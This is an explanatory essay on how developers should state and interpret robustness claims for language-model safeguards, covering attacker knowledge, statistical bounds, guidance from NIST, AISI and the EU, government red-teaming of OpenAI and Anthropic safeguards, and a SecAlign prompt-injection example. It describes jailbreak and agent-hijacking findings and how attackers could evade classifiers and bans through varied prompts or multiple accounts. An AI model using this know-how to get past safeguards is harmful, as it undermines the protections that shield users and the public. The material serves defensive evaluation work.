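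Extra knowledge never makes the best possible attack worse, but a team that knows more can still measure a lower success rate, because testers find only some attacks. Suppose five teams attack the same chatbot with the same access and budget, and differ only in what they know. The numbers are invented, and the last column ignores sampling error.

| Team's knowledge | Goals achieved, out of 100 | Minimum for the best possible attack |
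|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 12 | 12 |
| Description of the defence | 20 | 20 |
| Description and safety data | 30 | 30 |
| Description and reward model | 15 | 20 |
| Description, safety data and reward model | 18 | 30 |

The team with the description and the reward model achieved only 15 goals, but it could have run the attack that achieved 20, which needed only the description. An attacker at that team's level can therefore achieve at least 20. The attack that achieved 30 may depend on the safety data, so the team might not have been able to run it. The team with all three kinds of information could have run any of the attacks, so an attacker at its level can achieve at least 30. A developer who hired only that team would have measured 18% and might have called it the worst case.

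A successful attack therefore counts against claims of robustness to attackers who know at least as much and have at least the same access and budget. It doesn't count against claims about attackers who know less, so the 30 goals in the table don't show whether someone with only public information could achieve 12 goals or many more. It also doesn't count against claims about attackers with different knowledge, since two attackers can each know something the other doesn't.

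A robustness claim must state the attacker's query budget, because an attacker who can send only five queries cannot develop an attack that takes 800 practice queries, even if they are better informed. It must also give a date, because once someone publishes a working prompt, every attacker can reuse it with a single query, and a claim about attackers with public information can become false without any change to the model.

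Failures are harder to interpret. Schwinn and colleagues explain that attacks and mathematical proofs approach the true worst case from opposite sides:

success of the best attack found ≤ V ≤ limit proved by certification.

Certification proves that no permitted change to the input can cause more than a given amount of damage. It works for some small classifiers but faces major obstacles with language models, which are far larger and accept almost any text. In practice, testers usually have only the inequality's lower bound on V, so after a failed attack V could still be anywhere between zero and one.

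A failed attack by well-informed testers is still evidence that less-informed attackers will fail too. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find a working attack if one exists. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists. The testers' failure lowers that chance to about 9% if they would find such an attack 90% of the time, but only to about 41% if they would find it 30% of the time.

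Developers rarely know how good their testers are in this sense, but they could measure it. Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a particular hidden input, so that researchers can compare attack algorithms on a task they know is possible. A developer could give a similar model to its testers and see how often they get the key. A planted weakness may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so this would give only a rough estimate.

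### No successes in a small test

Even if testers use the best possible attack, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval fails when there are no successes, because it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval works better. For n trials with an observed success rate p̂, its upper end is

[p̂ + z²/2n + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

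where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With no successes, p̂ is zero and the expression simplifies to

z² / (n + z²).

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% |
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

A developer who sees no successes in ten trials therefore can't rule out a true success rate above one in four. Other methods give slightly different upper limits; the exact binomial method, for example, gives 31% for ten trials and about 7% for 50. Ten failures aren't good evidence of near-zero risk under any of these methods.

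These bounds assume that the tested goals are a random sample of the goals that matter. A tester may learn little more from fifty rewordings of one request than from the original. If testers try each of 50 goals ten times and count a goal as achieved after any success, they have 50 trials, not 500. The bounds account only for chance in which goals were sampled, not for the possibility of a better attack.

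### Many attempts at a small success rate

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer would need to hold the success rate to about 0.05% per attempt. Showing this with the Wilson bound would take roughly 7,500 trials with no successes.

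The classifier for Claude Fable 5 that Poireault described blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Up to 1% of attempts could get through, so an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts might have a chance of up to 63% that at least one succeeds. But a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so sending one prompt 100 times would achieve little. The attacker would need 100 versions that differ in ways that affect the score.

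Independence also fails when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of success on a randomly chosen request after 100 attempts is only about 43%. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the chance stays at 1% no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

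Attackers who learn from their failures can do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their first. Bans work in the opposite direction. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

An attacker who can open five accounts raises this to about 60%. A developer that relies on bans therefore has to state how many accounts it assumes an attacker can get.

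### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy of attacks provides much of the vocabulary for a complete robustness claim. Its definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the defences as well as the model, so it covers adaptive attacks. NIST also notes that attackers who can send queries can differ in how much control they have over the model's settings and whether they see token probabilities.

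NIST says results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. It asks researchers to try to break the defences they propose, and to report any loss of accuracy alongside robustness. But NIST's taxonomy doesn't set out a standard form for robustness claims.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, comes closer. It recommends five steps:

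1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. Describe the planned safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with outside parties either gathering or assessing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks may appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A developer might first turn a usage policy against cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. AISI considers it valuable to add "the threat actors being considered and any assumptions being made". This could cover the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, but the developer could also satisfy it by writing "a moderately skilled criminal", without specifying whether the criminal has read the paper about the company's classifiers.

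AISI also distinguishes safeguards inside the system from those that keep people out of it, such as bans, and from those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. This helps with the access part of a claim, because the tester can state which safeguards were active. The guidance doesn't cover security against model theft, so any claim about an attacker who has stolen the weights would need separate evidence.

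The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for signatories to make their safeguards sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks, and for evaluators to match the methods that would-be misusers could realistically apply. Both provisions depend on assumptions about the attacker, but neither includes a scale for how much the attacker knows about alignment training. Two companies could therefore follow the code and test against very different attackers.

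Smart Thinking's summary of a paper on outside evaluators' access to AI systems recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt the same definitions of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The paper is apparently the report by RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank. Shared definitions would remove some of the confusion described earlier, but the labels would still need a separate entry for knowledge.

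### Government testers with inside information

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers much more information than ordinary attackers have. The testers came from AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Those tests began in May 2025 and covered ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers by both AISI and CAISI.

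| | OpenAI's tests with AISI | Anthropic's tests with AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Internal policy on biological misuse; details of the safeguards' design | Safeguard architecture; known vulnerabilities; prohibited requests and evaluation criteria |
| Access | Prototype safeguards; models without certain guardrails; the written reasoning of the monitoring models; some mitigations switched off | Prototype safeguards; versions ranging from no protection to full protection; classifier scores |
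| Budget | No account bans; roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact during critical phases |
| Reported findings | More than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses |

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards. The testers were unusually well informed, but neither company lists its training examples, checkpoints or final weights among the things it shared. In the earlier notation, the testers had part of S, because they saw internal rules, and an approximation of J, from the monitors' reasoning or the classifiers' scores. They could not have run Yang and colleagues' attack, which relies on training checkpoints.

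Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching only that attack would have left similar ones open. OpenAI used AISI's jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and also fixed product settings that let harmful content through unchecked. Anthropic believes that detailed information helped testers focus on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That is plausible, but neither company reports a comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked the information, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

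OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have had the testers' information, tools or freedom from bans. Some of the failures would have been much harder for them to find. This is the correct way to treat a success by privileged testers, because that success doesn't carry over to attackers with fewer advantages.

By the end of the project, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably have caught a real attacker. OpenAI doesn't give the number of flags, which would be a good way to state a budget because it measures effort by the attacker's risk of getting caught.

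CAISI's separate test of ChatGPT Agent shows that an early failure can be misleading. The team had used early access to learn about the system's architecture and then found two new vulnerabilities in the released product. At first, the team thought OpenAI's other protections made these vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. If it had stopped there, it would have reported no successful attack. It later combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

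### Two system cards from September 2026

Developers usually publish their safety results in a system card, a document released with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier model, and cites offline tests and jailbreak testing by people inside and outside the company.

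The overview gives some clues about what these attackers knew. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, whose inventors could not have tuned them to Astra, and ran new automated tests with its latest internal attack systems. OpenAI could have given those systems as much information as it liked, but the overview doesn't specify what the company gave them or told the outside testers. Readers therefore can't place the result on a scale of attacker knowledge from this summary alone.

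In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the tests were the same. OpenAI presents the figure as evidence about the model's own training. It also has classifiers and other protections around the model, so the share of requests that get through the whole system could be lower.

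A claim that reports the remaining 8.5% also needs to state how many attempts the attacker gets. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one reply that isn't a refusal. If Astra instead always refused most requests and never refused the others, repeating a request wouldn't help. A reply that isn't a refusal may also be useless to the attacker.

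Anthropic released its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, two days before the Astra card. Its summary reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. This is more specific than the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where Anthropic wrote that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Naming a severity level at least limits which attacker goals the claim covers. But the significance of finding no such jailbreak also depends on how long the testers worked and whether they knew the safeguards' design.

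News reports partly show who did not take part in testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AISI did not get the model before release, although similar US organisations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of such tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasts this with 2025, when AISI had internal security information and could influence the safeguards before launch.

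AISI's absence doesn't make the result wrong, since the US testers may have been just as capable and Anthropic may have given them the same kind of information. But a list of participating organisations can't replace a statement of what each one knew, because having access to a model doesn't mean knowing how its safeguards work.

Developers could add this without revealing much. One line could state that outside testers had the filter design and classifier scores but no training data, and that they worked for a certain number of hours with bans switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on threat modelling where this line would fit.

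### Rewriting a vague claim

SecAlign, the defence against prompt injection that Yang and colleagues retested, is a useful example because they published most of the necessary details. A vague claim would be:

*SecAlign reduces attack success on Llama 3 to near zero.*

Their result for ordinary GCG supports this complete version:

*The attacker has the final weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SecAlign, and knows the user's request and the data that comes with it. The attacker can add text to the data and runs one GCG search of 500 steps per sample. The goal is to make the reply begin with a particular harmless word. The attack succeeded on 3 of 50 AlpacaFarm samples, or 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 16%.*

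The complete version describes one attack method, so the developer can claim 16% only for attackers limited to 500 steps of ordinary GCG. Shortening the claim to "at most 16% for attackers who have the final weights" would make it false, because these attackers could also interpolate between those weights and the public starting model. For attackers who have both models and enough computing time for this better method, the developer has to report 90%.
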